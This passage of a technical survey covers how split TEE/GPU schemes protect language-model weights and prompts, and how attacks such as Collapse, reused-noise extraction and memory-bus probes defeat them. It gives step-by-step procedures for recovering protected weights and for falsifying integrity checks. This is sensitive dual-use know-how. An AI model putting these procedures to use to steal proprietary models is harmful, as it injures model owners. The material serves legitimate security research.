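| Π, a permutation matrix | Reorders the columns | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

NNSplitter, a design from 2023, changes about 0.002% of the weights, or roughly 12 in a matrix of 768 by 768. The Magnitude design changes about 1%, or 5,900 in a matrix of the same size. A scheme that skips an operation sets the letter for that operation to a value that has no effect, such as a mask of zeros.

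Zhou and colleagues prove that this formula still covers the result when an owner reorders or repeats the four operations, as long as the TEE's work stays small. The proof rewrites any such sequence into the formula step by step. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle. Swapping columns a and b and then multiplying the results by 2 and 3 gives 2b and 3a, which is the same as multiplying a by 3 and b by 2 before swapping them. A low-rank mask is still low-rank after a shuffle or a rescaling, and the sum of two low-rank masks has a rank no higher than the sum of their ranks. The same reasoning works for sparse masks.

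An attack on the general form therefore works on every combination, including unpublished ones. The theorem covers only what a scheme does to the weight matrix, so it leaves out the one-fifth of the layers that Soter keeps in the TEE and the special training that TSQP uses. GroupCover is also outside the formula because it blends columns, as is ShadowNet because it gives the GPU the masks as well.

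### Finding the columns that two views share

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the thief sees several views of each matrix. Each view has a new L, D and Π but the same S, as in the published schemes that use S. The thief first matches the columns of one view to those of another.

The test for this uses rank, the largest number of columns that can be picked from a set so that none is a sum of multiples of the others. Two copies of one column with different multipliers count only once. Suppose the thief takes 80 columns from each of two views of a BERT layer whose masks have rank 2. If both sets come from the same 80 original columns, the 160 scrambled columns are all built from those 80 and two columns from each mask, so their rank is 84. The rank rises by one for each original column in the second set that is missing from the first, up to the maximum of 160.

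| Original columns that the two sets share | Rank of all 160 columns |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 160 |
| 8 | 156 |
| 40 | 124 |
| 79 | 85 |
| 80 | 84 |

The thief uses the test as follows.

1. Draw 80 columns at random from each view. In a layer of 768 columns, two such sets share more than four columns about 94% of the time, which is enough to lower the rank. If they don't, draw again.
2. Replace columns in the second set one at a time, keeping each replacement that lowers the rank, until the rank reaches 84. The two sets now come from the same 80 original columns.
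3. Drop one column from each set. If the two dropped columns were copies of the same original, the rest have rank 83, and otherwise 84. Repeat this until all 80 are in pairs.
4. Add one unmatched column to each set. The rank is 85 if they match and 86 if they don't. Continue until no columns are left.

The last step needs at most about 237,000 rank tests for the remaining 688 columns, so the work again grows with n² rather than n!. The thief doesn't need a public base model or any training data, because one view serves as the reference for another. This gives only the relative order of the views, so the thief doesn't yet know where any column belongs in the original matrix.

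### Removing the mask with four views

Four aligned views are enough to remove the low-rank mask, again without a base model. The thief splits them into two pairs and looks for the mask directions in each pair.

For one pair of BERT views with rank-2 masks, the thief takes four original columns and collects both views' copies of them, eight columns in all. These eight columns span an eight-dimensional space, made up of four weight directions and the four directions of the two masks. Another four original columns give a second such space, with different weight directions but the same mask directions. The two spaces share only the mask directions, so the thief can find them by computing the intersection.

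The second pair of views has masks in other directions, so the numbers hidden in the first pair are visible in the second. Suppose a private column is (3, 1, 2). In one view from the first pair it appears as (20, 2, 4), and the thief has found that this pair's masks affect only the first number. In one view from the second pair it appears as (3, 10, 2), and that pair's masks affect only the second number. The third number is unmasked in both views and is twice as large in the first, so the first view's multiplier must be twice the second's. Without its mask, the first number in the first view should therefore be 2 × 3 = 6. The thief now has (6, 2, 4), which is the private column times 2.

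Real masks don't line up with individual numbers, but the calculation is the same. For each column, the thief solves 768 equations for nine unknowns. The result is (W + S)D, with the columns still in one secret order.

Changing the mask lets this thief use Collapse to recover the owner's weights along the mask's own directions, which a single view doesn't allow. ArrowRevelio has to fill in the public model's weights along those directions, which hurts its copies more as the mask's rank rises. The difference is tiny at rank 2. At rank 64, Zhou and colleagues' mathematical conditions should still hold, so a thief with four views could in principle make a better copy than ArrowRevelio does, but Zhou and colleagues don't report a test at that rank.

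### Finishing with a base model and a little data

The thief still has to find the absolute order of the columns, their lengths and the numbers that the sparse mask changed, and needs a public base model to do so.

The thief finds the columns' order and approximate lengths by comparing them with the base model's columns, as in ArrowMatch. This still works because the sparse mask changes so few numbers that each column's direction barely changes. To find the changed numbers, the thief scales each base-model column to fit its matching column and marks the entries that differ most. The thief then replaces those entries with the base model's weights and corrects the remaining errors by training on a little labelled data.

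If the owner had never released a base model, Collapse would stop before this stage. The thief would have removed the low-rank mask but would still have a matrix in a secret order, which is the harder case described earlier.

Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse on the ten combinations of model and task for which the scrambled weights alone had been useless. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies and the accuracy of copies of the largest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MNLI.

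| Protection | Average of ten combinations | Qwen2.5-1.5B on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain weights) | 91.11% | 91.41% |
| NNSplitter | 90.54% | 89.26% |
| LoRO | 90.63% | 89.26% |
| TSQP | 90.53% | 90.23% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% | 89.65% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% | 88.48% |
| All four operations together | 89.97% | 89.28% |
| Whole model in the TEE (black-box) | 62.51% | 72.36% |

The copies averaged between 90.0% and 90.6%, whichever scheme protected the model. No copy scored more than three percentage points below the one made from plain weights for the same model and task. Combining all four operations lowered the copies' average by about half a percentage point compared with using one.

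Each figure comes from a single run, and all the tasks are classification, so the results don't show how well a stolen copy writes text. The final training doesn't explain the attack's success. In three runs on BERT and MNLI, the attack aligned 100% of the columns between views, recovered the low-rank mask almost exactly, and returned 100% of the columns to their original places. It also found about 99% of the numbers that the sparse mask had changed.

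An owner could also change the sparse mask. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of Collapse for this case but don't measure it. The thief repeats each rank test on small random groups of rows and uses the lowest rank that keeps appearing, since a group with no changed numbers gives the right rank. This should work for a mask as sparse as NNSplitter's. Telling a rank of 156 from 160 takes at least 160 rows, so a test covers 25,600 numbers, and about 60% of tests would contain no changed number. At Magnitude's 1%, each test would contain about 256 changed numbers, and almost no test would have none. The thief could use smaller sets of columns, but these would seldom share enough columns by chance. Regularly changing a 1% mask might therefore block this part of the attack, but it wouldn't affect an attack that needs only one view.

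### A repair that blends columns and rows

All four operations keep each private column separate, so Zhou and colleagues propose a fifth that blends columns in pairs. For columns a and b and two secret numbers α and β, the GPU gets

a + βb  and  αa + (1 + αβ)b

With α = 2 and β = 3, the blended columns are a + 3b and 2a + 7b. If the true answers are Xa = 4 and Xb = 1, the GPU returns 7 and 15, and the TEE recovers 7 × 7 − 3 × 15 = 4 and 15 − 2 × 7 = 1. Recovering each answer takes at most two multiplications, so the TEE's work stays at O(nl). The pairs are secret, and the owner also shuffles the blended columns.

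The rows get the same treatment. The owner blends the rows of the weight matrix in secret pairs, and the TEE blends the columns of the input in a way that cancels this. The full form is

W′ = M_X⁻¹(W + L + S)M_W

where M_X and M_W are the two blending matrices. Neither the rows nor the columns of W′ now point in the direction of any one private row or column.

Against this defence, Collapse's copies averaged 62.23%, the same as black-box copies of the same models, but individual results varied widely. For Qwen2.5-0.5B judging whether reviews are positive, the copy reached 66.94%, compared with 51.17% for a black-box copy, so the scrambled weights still helped the thief considerably. For ViT-Base, the copy reached only 53.40%, compared with 68.44% for a black-box copy, but a thief could still get the higher figure by ignoring the scrambled weights. One BERT block took 903 milliseconds with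 the new defence and 923 with ArrowCloak.

Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse with the same settings they had used on the older schemes. They did not try an attack adapted to the new defence, and they claim no formal guarantee for the defence. ArrowCloak had also passed a test against the attack it was meant to stop.

If the owner blended only the columns, each column on the GPU would be a combination of two private columns, and a thief could look for the pair of public columns whose combination best matches it. A layer of 768 columns has about 295,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Blending the rows as well prevents this direct comparison because it also mixes the numbers within each column, so the thief would have to work out the row and column pairs together. Each blending matrix contains only 768 secret numbers, apart from the pairing and the order, while each view gives the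 thief 589,824 numbers. The data probably contain enough information to determine the secrets, but nobody has published an efficient way to extract them.

### Reusing the noise that hides the data

Collapse uses the weights on the GPU. The noise attack mentioned earlier needs no public base model. It uses the data that pass between the TEE and the GPU, and it works because the TEE reuses its noise.

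TransLinkGuard's TEE adds noise m to a list of numbers a before shuffling it, and later subtracts mW_b, the noise's product with the feed-forward matrix. If m is new each time, the TEE has to compute mW_b itself, which is the multiplication it was meant to offload. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026) reports that with fresh noise, LLaMA-3 8B on an SGX processor took 187 seconds to produce the first word of its answer to a 128-token prompt.

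Designers can avoid the delay by preparing a small table in advance. The TEE stores K lists of noise, n₁ to n_K, and their products with W_b. For each use it draws random coefficients and computes

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K  and  mW_b = α₁(n₁W_b) + … + α_K(n_K W_b)

With ten lists, the table takes 0.7 MB per layer, compared with 224 MB for the matrix, and the first word appears after 3.6 seconds. Soter, TSQP and Tempo reuse prepared values like this. TransLinkGuard describes using fresh noise, but the Rutgers researchers who developed the attack argue that it would also have to reuse prepared values for a large model.

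The noise looks random but always lies in the same K directions. Suppose a has four numbers and the table has one list, n = (1, 2, 3, 5). The secret order puts the third number first, then the first, fourth and second.

1. The customer replaces a with (0, 0, 0, 0). The TEE draws a coefficient of 2 and returns (6, 2, 10, 4). All noise must therefore be a multiple of (3, 1, 5, 2).
2. The customer sends (1, 0, 0, 0). The TEE draws a coefficient of 4 and returns (12, 5, 20, 8).
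3. Four times (3, 1, 5, 2) is (12, 4, 20, 8). Only the second number differs, so the first position of a has moved to the second place.

One more query for each position reveals the whole order. With ten lists, the customer sends slightly more than ten queries of zeros to find all the noise directions, and filters them out of every later answer.

Knowing the order of the feed-forward step lets the customer unscramble W_b. The customer then repeats the procedure where the TEE shuffles the layer's output, which gives the next layer's order and lets them unscramble its matrices. They get the first layer's order from the shuffled input to the model.

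| Model | Queries for one layer's feed-forward order | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, recovering the feed-forward orders for all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B takes a little over three hours on a single processor thread, and the other orders involve shorter lists. The thief gets an exact copy without any training. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 under protection.

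A larger table doesn't stop the attack. The attack time grows in proportion to K, the number of lists in the table, and a TEE with 128 MB can hold at most 56 lists for LLaMA-3 8B. Choosing a random subset of the lists for each use also fails, because the noise still lies in the same directions and the customer can find all of them with more queries.

The attack requires a customer who tampers with the messages, whereas Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues assume one who only records them. But a thief who owns the device has little reason not to tamper. The researchers ran the attack on a simulation of the protocol, and they acknowledge that a TEE could check for odd inputs, such as repeated zeros, and end the session.

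A TEE could also check the GPU's work, which might expose a customer who swaps in false numbers. Soter and TSQP do this by mixing the real data with test inputs whose answers the TEE already has. But the test inputs are also combinations of a fixed set, which has ten members in Soter. The researchers collected two batches of traffic and computed the directions common to both, much as Collapse finds a mask. Those directions belong to the test inputs, so an attacker can answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

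Single-use noise would remove the flaw. A trusted server could compute the noise in advance and send it to the device, but the device would then need a network connection and a steady supply of noise. For LLaMA-3 8B, the products mW_b take up about 0.5 MB per token across all layers, so an exchange of 1,000 tokens would use roughly 500 MB.

### A new secret for new data

Changing the secret works better when the data it hides also change. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) uses this approach to protect users' prompts on a cloud company's GPUs. The weights can be public, and the GPUs hold them in plain form, so GELO does not stop anyone from copying the model.

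A trusted GPU holds the hidden states H, a table with one row for each token in the batch. It draws a random invertible matrix A and sends AH to an ordinary GPU, which multiplies it by the weights. The trusted GPU then undoes the mixing:

A⁻¹(AH · W) = HW

Each batch has a new A and new text. Belikov and Fedotov argue that an observer therefore learns nothing more about one batch by seeing the others, provided the texts are unrelated. Attacks like Collapse need something that stays the same between views, and here only the public weights stay the same.

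The method doesn't carry over to secret weights. A has one row and one column per token, so for a batch of 512 tokens it is only 512 × 512. Blending all 4,096 columns of a weight matrix in the same way would take a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and undoing the blend would take as much computation as the multiplication the owner wanted to offload.

Even for prompts, the savings are doubtful. Belikov and Fedotov report that GELO takes 20 to 30% longer than sending the data unprotected, for typical batch sizes. Copying data between the GPUs accounts for most of the time in both cases. With 512 tokens, preparing A, mixing and unmixing took 2.8 milliseconds, while the multiplication took 0.44 milliseconds. If the trusted GPU is about as fast as the other one, it could have done the multiplication in less time than it took to hide the data.

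Belikov and Fedotov tested the protection with standard methods for separating mixed signals. Without further measures, the best method recovered some hidden states almost exactly in batches of 256 tokens or more. Adding 5% random rows, each ten times as long as a normal one, cut the similarity between recovered and original states to below 0.28 for at least 95% of the rows. Belikov and Fedotov say they offer no cryptographic proof.

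These tests don't cover an attacker who uses the public weights to check guesses. Mixing the rows of H doesn't change their span, the set of vectors that can be built by adding multiples of the rows, and extra rows only enlarge it. An attacker could guess the first token of a prompt, compute its hidden state with the public model, and check whether that state is in the span. The state for a right guess always is, apart from rounding errors, and the state for a wrong guess should not be if the batch has fewer than 4,096 rows, the length of each row. The attacker could then guess the second token, and so on, as Thomas and colleagues did with shuffled hidden states. Nobody seems to have tried this on GELO, and rounding might make the check unreliable. Batches of more than 4,096 tokens would defeat it, but at that size the measured overhead is 33% and rising.

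## Schemes with security proofs and protection by hardware

Zhou and colleagues propose pairwise blending as a repair. It makes theft harder but has no security proof. Other designers blend many more columns at once, and some claim to have proved that the scrambled weights reveal nothing. An owner can also run the whole model inside protected hardware instead of scrambling the weights.

### Blending larger groups of columns

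Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) began *GroupCover* with an attack on earlier schemes. The attack recovered about 97% of a protected model, which they attributed to the schemes' weak randomness. GroupCover, as described earlier, hides each column in a secret blend of its whole group.

With 768 columns in twelve groups of 64, the TEE does a twelfth as many multiplications as the GPU. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that GroupCover adds 19% to an unprotected model's running time and protects it about as well as running the whole model in the TEE. Zheng and colleagues measured its speed at 56% of normal, which means each run takes about 79% longer. They used different networks and their own baseline, so the slowdown for a given product could be between 19% and 79% or outside that range.

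A public base model probably weakens this scheme too. If a thief works out which 64 public columns correspond to a scrambled column's group, least squares can estimate the 64 blending factors from the scrambled column's 768 numbers, and the thief can then undo the blend. The fit would absorb the part of the owner's changes that lies along the 64 public columns, about a twelfth of the total, and the thief would get the rest. With four groups, the thief would get three quarters. For a square matrix, then, the share of the owner's changes that stays hidden is about the same as the share of the work that the TEE does. Nobody seems to have tried this attack, and finding the groups could be difficult.

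*SLIM*, a design by Wang, Guan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, blends columns with Householder matrices. A Householder matrix reflects a list of numbers in a mirror whose direction is secret. For example, one such reflection subtracts half the sum of four numbers from each of them, so (3, 1, 2, 4), whose sum is 10, becomes (−2, −4, −3, −1). Applying the same reflection again restores the original list. The computation needed for a reflection grows with the length of the list rather than with its square. SLIM reflects blocks of columns, shuffles them, and repeats both steps to spread the blending across blocks.

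Wang, Guan and colleagues report that SLIM reaches speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier obfuscation schemes, but this figure does not measure how much slower the model runs than an unprotected one. They claim "robust security guarantees" in their abstract without naming a theorem or an assumption, so SLIM belongs with the heuristic designs unless a proof backs the claim. If the owner applies only reflections and shuffles to the columns of a matrix W, the transformed matrix W′ satisfies W′W′ᵀ = WWᵀ, as it does after a simple permutation. If the owner also applies them to the rows, the singular values still stay the same. A thief could use those values to identify the base model, although that alone would not give them a copy.

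SLIM also saves time by letting scrambled data pass through several layers before the TEE has to process it. Amulet takes this idea much further.

### Leaving the mask on until the end

If an owner blends all the columns of a matrix by multiplying it by a random dense matrix, least squares no longer helps the thief, because there are as many unknowns as numbers to fit. Undoing that blend after every layer would take the TEE as much computation as the layer's multiplication itself. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by undoing the blend only after the model has finished.

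Let P, Q₀ and Q₁ be secret random matrices. The TEE turns the input X into PXQ₀, and the GPU holds W′ = Q₀⁻¹WQ₁. The GPU computes

PXQ₀ · Q₀⁻¹WQ₁ = P(XW)Q₁

The layer's correct output is hidden by a new mask, Q₁, which the next layer's weights are built to cancel. P changes with every query, while the other two stay the same. The TEE masks the input, the GPU runs the entire model, and the TEE unmasks the output.

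Activation functions are harder to run on masked data, because ReLU's output depends on which of the original numbers are negative. The TEE therefore prepares extra matrices for the GPU. Multiplying by these turns the masked data into a shuffled list with several copies of each hidden value, each multiplied by a random positive factor. For example, with factors of 0.5 and 0.2, the hidden values 2 and −1 become 1, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.2 in a secret order. ReLU correctly turns the two negative numbers into zero, and further multiplications restore the mask.

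Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on twelve models, from the image classifier AlexNet to GPT2-XL, using a laptop with an SGX processor and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super GPU. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model. Running everything inside the TEE took eight or nine times as long as Amulet. Protection did not change the predicted class in any test.

Those times leave out the new random material that the TEE has to prepare for each query, which took 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues propose preparing it while the device is idle. They tested GPT-2 on classifying reviews, which takes one pass through the model. Generating text takes one pass per token, so a 100-token answer would need about 72 seconds of preparation if every pass used new material. Scrambling also makes the model larger. ResNet-152 grew from 223 MB to 677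 MB.

### What Amulet's theorems cover

Mao and colleagues claim to prove that a layer's weights have zero mutual information with everything the customer sees, over any number of queries, even if the customer chooses the inputs. Mutual information measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proofs assume that the TEE is secure and that the secret matrices are uniformly random among invertible matrices. Amulet doesn't try to protect the user's prompt, because the user owns the device.

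The second assumption can't hold exactly for real numbers, because there is no uniform distribution over all invertible real matrices. Mao and colleagues instead draw the entries from between −1 and 1. If an owner made every weight a thousand times larger, the scrambled weights would also be a thousand times larger, and an observer could tell. The scrambled weights therefore leak a small amount of information about the original weights.

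The activation step leaks more. All the random factors for ReLU are positive, so the customer can count the positive numbers on the GPU and learn what share of the layer's hidden values is positive. In a layer with one input and two neurons, for example, an input of 1 makes both neurons positive if the weights are (1, 1), but only one if they are (1, −1). The customer can tell these layers apart with a single query, which contradicts the theorem. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU instead of ReLU, and scaled copies give wrong answers for GELU. The designers therefore include a factor of exactly 1, so the layer's true values appear among the numbers on the GPU, in shuffled order.

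A thief may not need the original weights to use a model protected by Amulet. As in the small network with both layers reordered, every scrambled matrix fits the next one, so the GPU can run them without help. The TEE keeps only the masks at the two ends secret.

Suppose the customer submits one input at a time, as in Mao and colleagues' speed tests. P is then a single random number p. If we ignore the layer's constants, the GPU holds p · xB after the first layer, where x is the input and B = W₁Q₁. The customer can find B as follows.

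1. Submit (1, 0) and read (2, 1) from the GPU.
2. Submit (0, 1) and read (0, 2).
3. Submit (1, 1) and read (3, 7.5).
4. Find the multiples of the first two results that add up to the third. These are 1.5 and 3, since 1.5 × (2, 1) + 3 × (0, 2) = (3, 7.5).

The rows of B are therefore (3, 1.5) and (0, 6), up to a shared factor. A real layer would take about two queries for each input number. The customer can now carry out the TEE's first step without the TEE. For the activations, the customer can reuse the prepared matrices from one query. At the model's output, the mask for a classifier with ten classes is a 10 × 10 table, and the customer can fit its 100 numbers to the labels the TEE returns.

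The customer would then have a working copy in which every inner weight is still scrambled. This attack is an inference from the published equations, and nobody seems to have tested it or published any other attack on Amulet. If it works, Mao and colleagues are wrong to conclude that the scrambled model reveals no more than a black box that returns labels. Amulet is fast because it removes the TEE's steps from the individual layers. TransLinkGuard keeps a TEE step in every layer, so it is less exposed to this attack, because the thief would have to replace all of those steps.

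### Shuffled results and differential privacy

Encrypted inference also gives a user shuffled values from inside a model. In the systems that Kim and Lee attacked, the server shuffles each layer's results and adds noise before the user decrypts them. As described earlier, d + 1 queries were enough to extract an exact summary of a layer with d inputs, and 5,712 queries were enough for all the matrix layers of ResNet-20.

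The designers of these systems had appealed to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a result would look almost the same if one secret value behind it had been different. In one version, the shuffle model, which suits surveys, each person adds noise to their own answer and a trusted party then shuffles all the answers. Shuffling strengthens the protection because nobody can tell whose answer is whose, but each person's noise must already hide their answer to some extent.

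Kim and Lee show that this condition can't hold in encrypted inference, because the noise has to be small enough for the user's computer to get the right answer. If a layer's true result is 7 and the noise is 0.2, the user gets 7.2 and rounds it to 7, and an attacker can do the same. The noise is therefore too small to hide the individual results, which leaves no protection for shuffling to strengthen. Kim and Lee add that some of the privacy guarantees are about hiding the user's input from the server, which doesn't hide the weights from the user.

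They also confirmed the attack, layer by layer, on larger image classifiers, including the transformer ViT-B/16. Suppressing the leaked quantities made the models useless. The attack is less damaging than ArrowMatch because it gives a summary of each layer, not a working copy. But its target was supposed to be safer, because the weights never leave the owner's server.

### A proof mainly about prompts

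*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a design from Peking University and Tencent. Talaria has the most formal security definition of the three, but its main purpose is to hide users' prompts and the model's answers from a cloud company, which holds the weights in plain form. Each user gets a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE large enough to hold a whole virtual machine. The CVM runs the parts of the model that don't involve weights, and the company's ordinary GPUs do the matrix products.

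The CVM hides its data E with a mask M before sending them to the GPU. To remove the mask, it needs MW, but it isn't allowed to know W. The two sides therefore prepare for this in advance. The CVM picks a matrix M_pub with m rows, fewer than the model's width d, and the GPU returns M_pubW. For each token, the CVM draws a new secret matrix M_pvt, uses M = M_pvt · M_pub as the mask, and recovers

EW = (E + M)W − M_pvt · (M_pubW)

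Talaria also aims to hide the weights from the user. Huang and colleagues prove that M_pubW doesn't determine W, because it gives only m equations for the d unknowns in each column, so infinitely many matrices fit. They list several conditions: the user must have no other strong information about the weights, the company must never issue a second M_pubW for the same matrix, and the user must not be able to read the data inside the CVM. A user who could read a layer's inputs and outputs could solve for W.

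If the company fine-tuned a public model, the first condition fails. With the default setting, m = d/2, a user who extracted M_pubW from the CVM could subtract M_pub times the public weights and learn the company's changes exactly in half of all directions. The memory figures are consistent with this, since the CVM uses 8.3 GB for Qwen3-8B, compared with 16.2 GB if it holds the complete model. An infinite set of candidates is therefore as weak a guarantee here as the huge feasible set was for ShadowNet.

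The proof about prompts has a similar gap. It assumes that the mask covers every direction, and Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove a mask confined to a publicly known subspace. Talaria's mask is confined in this way, because M_pub is public and has fewer than d rows. They acknowledge this as a trade-off, since a full set of rows would reveal W. They measured the risk by running an attack on only the uncovered part of each hidden state, using prompts that people had written for an image generator.

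| Rows in M_pub, relative to the model's width | Share of directions the mask leaves uncovered | Tokens the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.16% |
| 0.5 (default) | 50% | 1.24% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2.44% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5.44% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 6.35% |
| No mask | 100% | 96.87% |

The last two rows suggest that the attack is weak, because with 99% of the directions visible it should do almost as well as with no mask. A cloud company could use a simpler attack. It knows the list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and could remove the masked directions from each list. In the first layer, where each hidden state depends on a single token, it could then look for the list that matches what it sees. Nobody seems to have tested this on Talaria.

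Talaria doesn't protect a vendor's weights on someone else's GPU, because the party running the GPU has to hold them in plain form. MOSAIC, the system based on Learning with Errors, does mask the weights, but it is much slower. At the speeds that *Maverick* reports, MOSAIC would generate about two tokens a second on four H200 GPUs if its trusted and untrusted steps run one after the other. Maverick's system generated text 10 to 12 times faster, not counting the time to prepare its masks.

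### Running the whole model in protected hardware

An owner who keeps all the weights inside a TEE doesn't need to scramble them, but on ordinary processors the model then runs much more slowly. In *LoRO*, Xiong reports that running a model entirely in a TEE took 112 times as long as running it unprotected, while LoRO's low-rank masks took 1.49 times as long. Mao and colleagues' figures imply a slowdown of roughly 22 to 43 times, and Zhang and colleagues reported about 50 times. These figures differ so much partly because a small TEE has to keep moving weights in and out of its protected memory, especially with a larger model. LoRO's speed is of little use to a vendor, however, because Collapse has produced copies of LoRO-protected models that are nearly as accurate as those made from plain weights.

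Newer designs bring the accelerator into the protected area so that the TEE no longer has to do the arithmetic itself. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this for Arm TrustZone, which is common in phones. Wang, Shi and colleagues had to solve two problems, the first of which is memory. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 4 GB even with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and other apps can't use that space if the weights stay in protected memory between requests. If the phone frees the memory, it has to load the model again for the next request.

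Reloading is slow because TrustZone needs large unbroken stretches of memory, which the phone must first clear, and because the phone then has to read the encrypted file from storage and decrypt it. The EuroSys 2026 version of the paper (Wang, 2026) reports that the straightforward approach delays the first word of an answer by up to 11.6 seconds for Llama-3-8B. The system was designed to reduce this delay. The second problem is that the phone's neural processing unit, its chip for matrix arithmetic, also has to serve ordinary apps, and switching it between those and the protected model must be both fast and secure.

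On Arm chips without newer security features, virtualisation can also protect the weights. A small trusted layer beneath the operating system can assign the accelerator to a protected virtual machine and prevent everything else from reaching the memory the two use. The weights stay in plain form inside that memory, so they don't need to be unscrambled. But the vendor needs the phone maker's cooperation to install and protect the trusted layer.

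Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a protected mode that lets them join a CVM on the host processor. The GPU computes at nearly full speed once the data are inside, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between the two chips. Benchmarks of language models on these GPUs have generally found slowdowns below 10%, compared with a factor of 2.8 or more for Amulet. Given the attacks on schemes with less overhead than Amulet, the protected mode offers the best trade-off between security and speed for the owner of a model on rented GPUs.

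Huang and colleagues found that confidential GPUs became slow with many users at once, but their baseline gave each user a private copy of the model in a separate confidential virtual machine, which keeps users' prompts apart. An owner who only wants to protect the weights can run one copy for all customers and avoid most of the slowdown.

The protected mode helps the other two parties less. Mao and colleagues point out that most of these chips are for cloud computing, and that phones and laptops don't have them. Volunteers who train a model on home GPUs don't have them either. This is largely why designers still offload scrambled weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, which described the attack on reused noise, also gives limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators as reasons.

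### Attacks on the trusted hardware

Every design described here fails if the attacker can read the TEE's secrets, and the proofs assume the TEE is secure. Zhou and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks and attacks that exploit a processor's speculative execution. Huang and colleagues exclude side channels, physical attacks and tampering in the supply chain. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have successfully attacked neural networks inside TEEs through side channels, and suggest adding separate defences, such as randomising the memory layout.

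A secret permutation is particularly exposed to side channels that reveal memory addresses. The TEE undoes the permutation by copying numbers from one place in memory to another, so the sequence of addresses reveals the permutation. Processors move memory in blocks of 64 bytes, which hold sixteen 32-bit numbers. An attacker who could see which block the TEE read for each output would narrow that column's position from 768 possibilities to 16. The TEE can prevent this by reading every block each time, but that takes longer. Estimates that count only the arithmetic inside the TEE omit this extra time.

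Physical attacks are harder to prevent in software. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. Both use an inexpensive probe placed between a server's processor and its memory modules. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted result. By watching for repeats, the researchers recovered the processor's keys for signing attestations. WireTap worked against Intel's SGX, and TEE.fail worked against newer Intel and AMD servers. TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's protected mode, which relies on the host processor's attestation.

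A stolen attestation key is enough to defeat Amulet without a mathematical attack. Before a device receives the model, its TEE proves to the vendor's server that it is genuine, and the server then gives it the encrypted weights and the key to decrypt them. A thief who can sign false attestations could run the same exchange from an ordinary program and obtain the plain weights. Other designs, whether they scramble the model or keep all of it in a TEE, usually have to deliver their secrets the same way.

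Intel and AMD don't promise to stop an attacker who can tamper with the hardware. The owner of a model running on a rented GPU therefore has to trust the cloud company's physical security and staff. That risk may be acceptable, since the company has a reputation to lose and would have to attach probes to machines in its own data centre. A customer who owns the device, however, can attack it in private for as long as necessary. Phones are harder to probe than servers because their memory often sits directly on top of the processor. But TrustZone does not by itself encrypt that memory, so an attacker who reaches it may be able to read its contents.

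A manufacturer can revoke a stolen attestation key, and a vendor can then refuse to send anything more to that device, but neither can take back the weights the device has already received.
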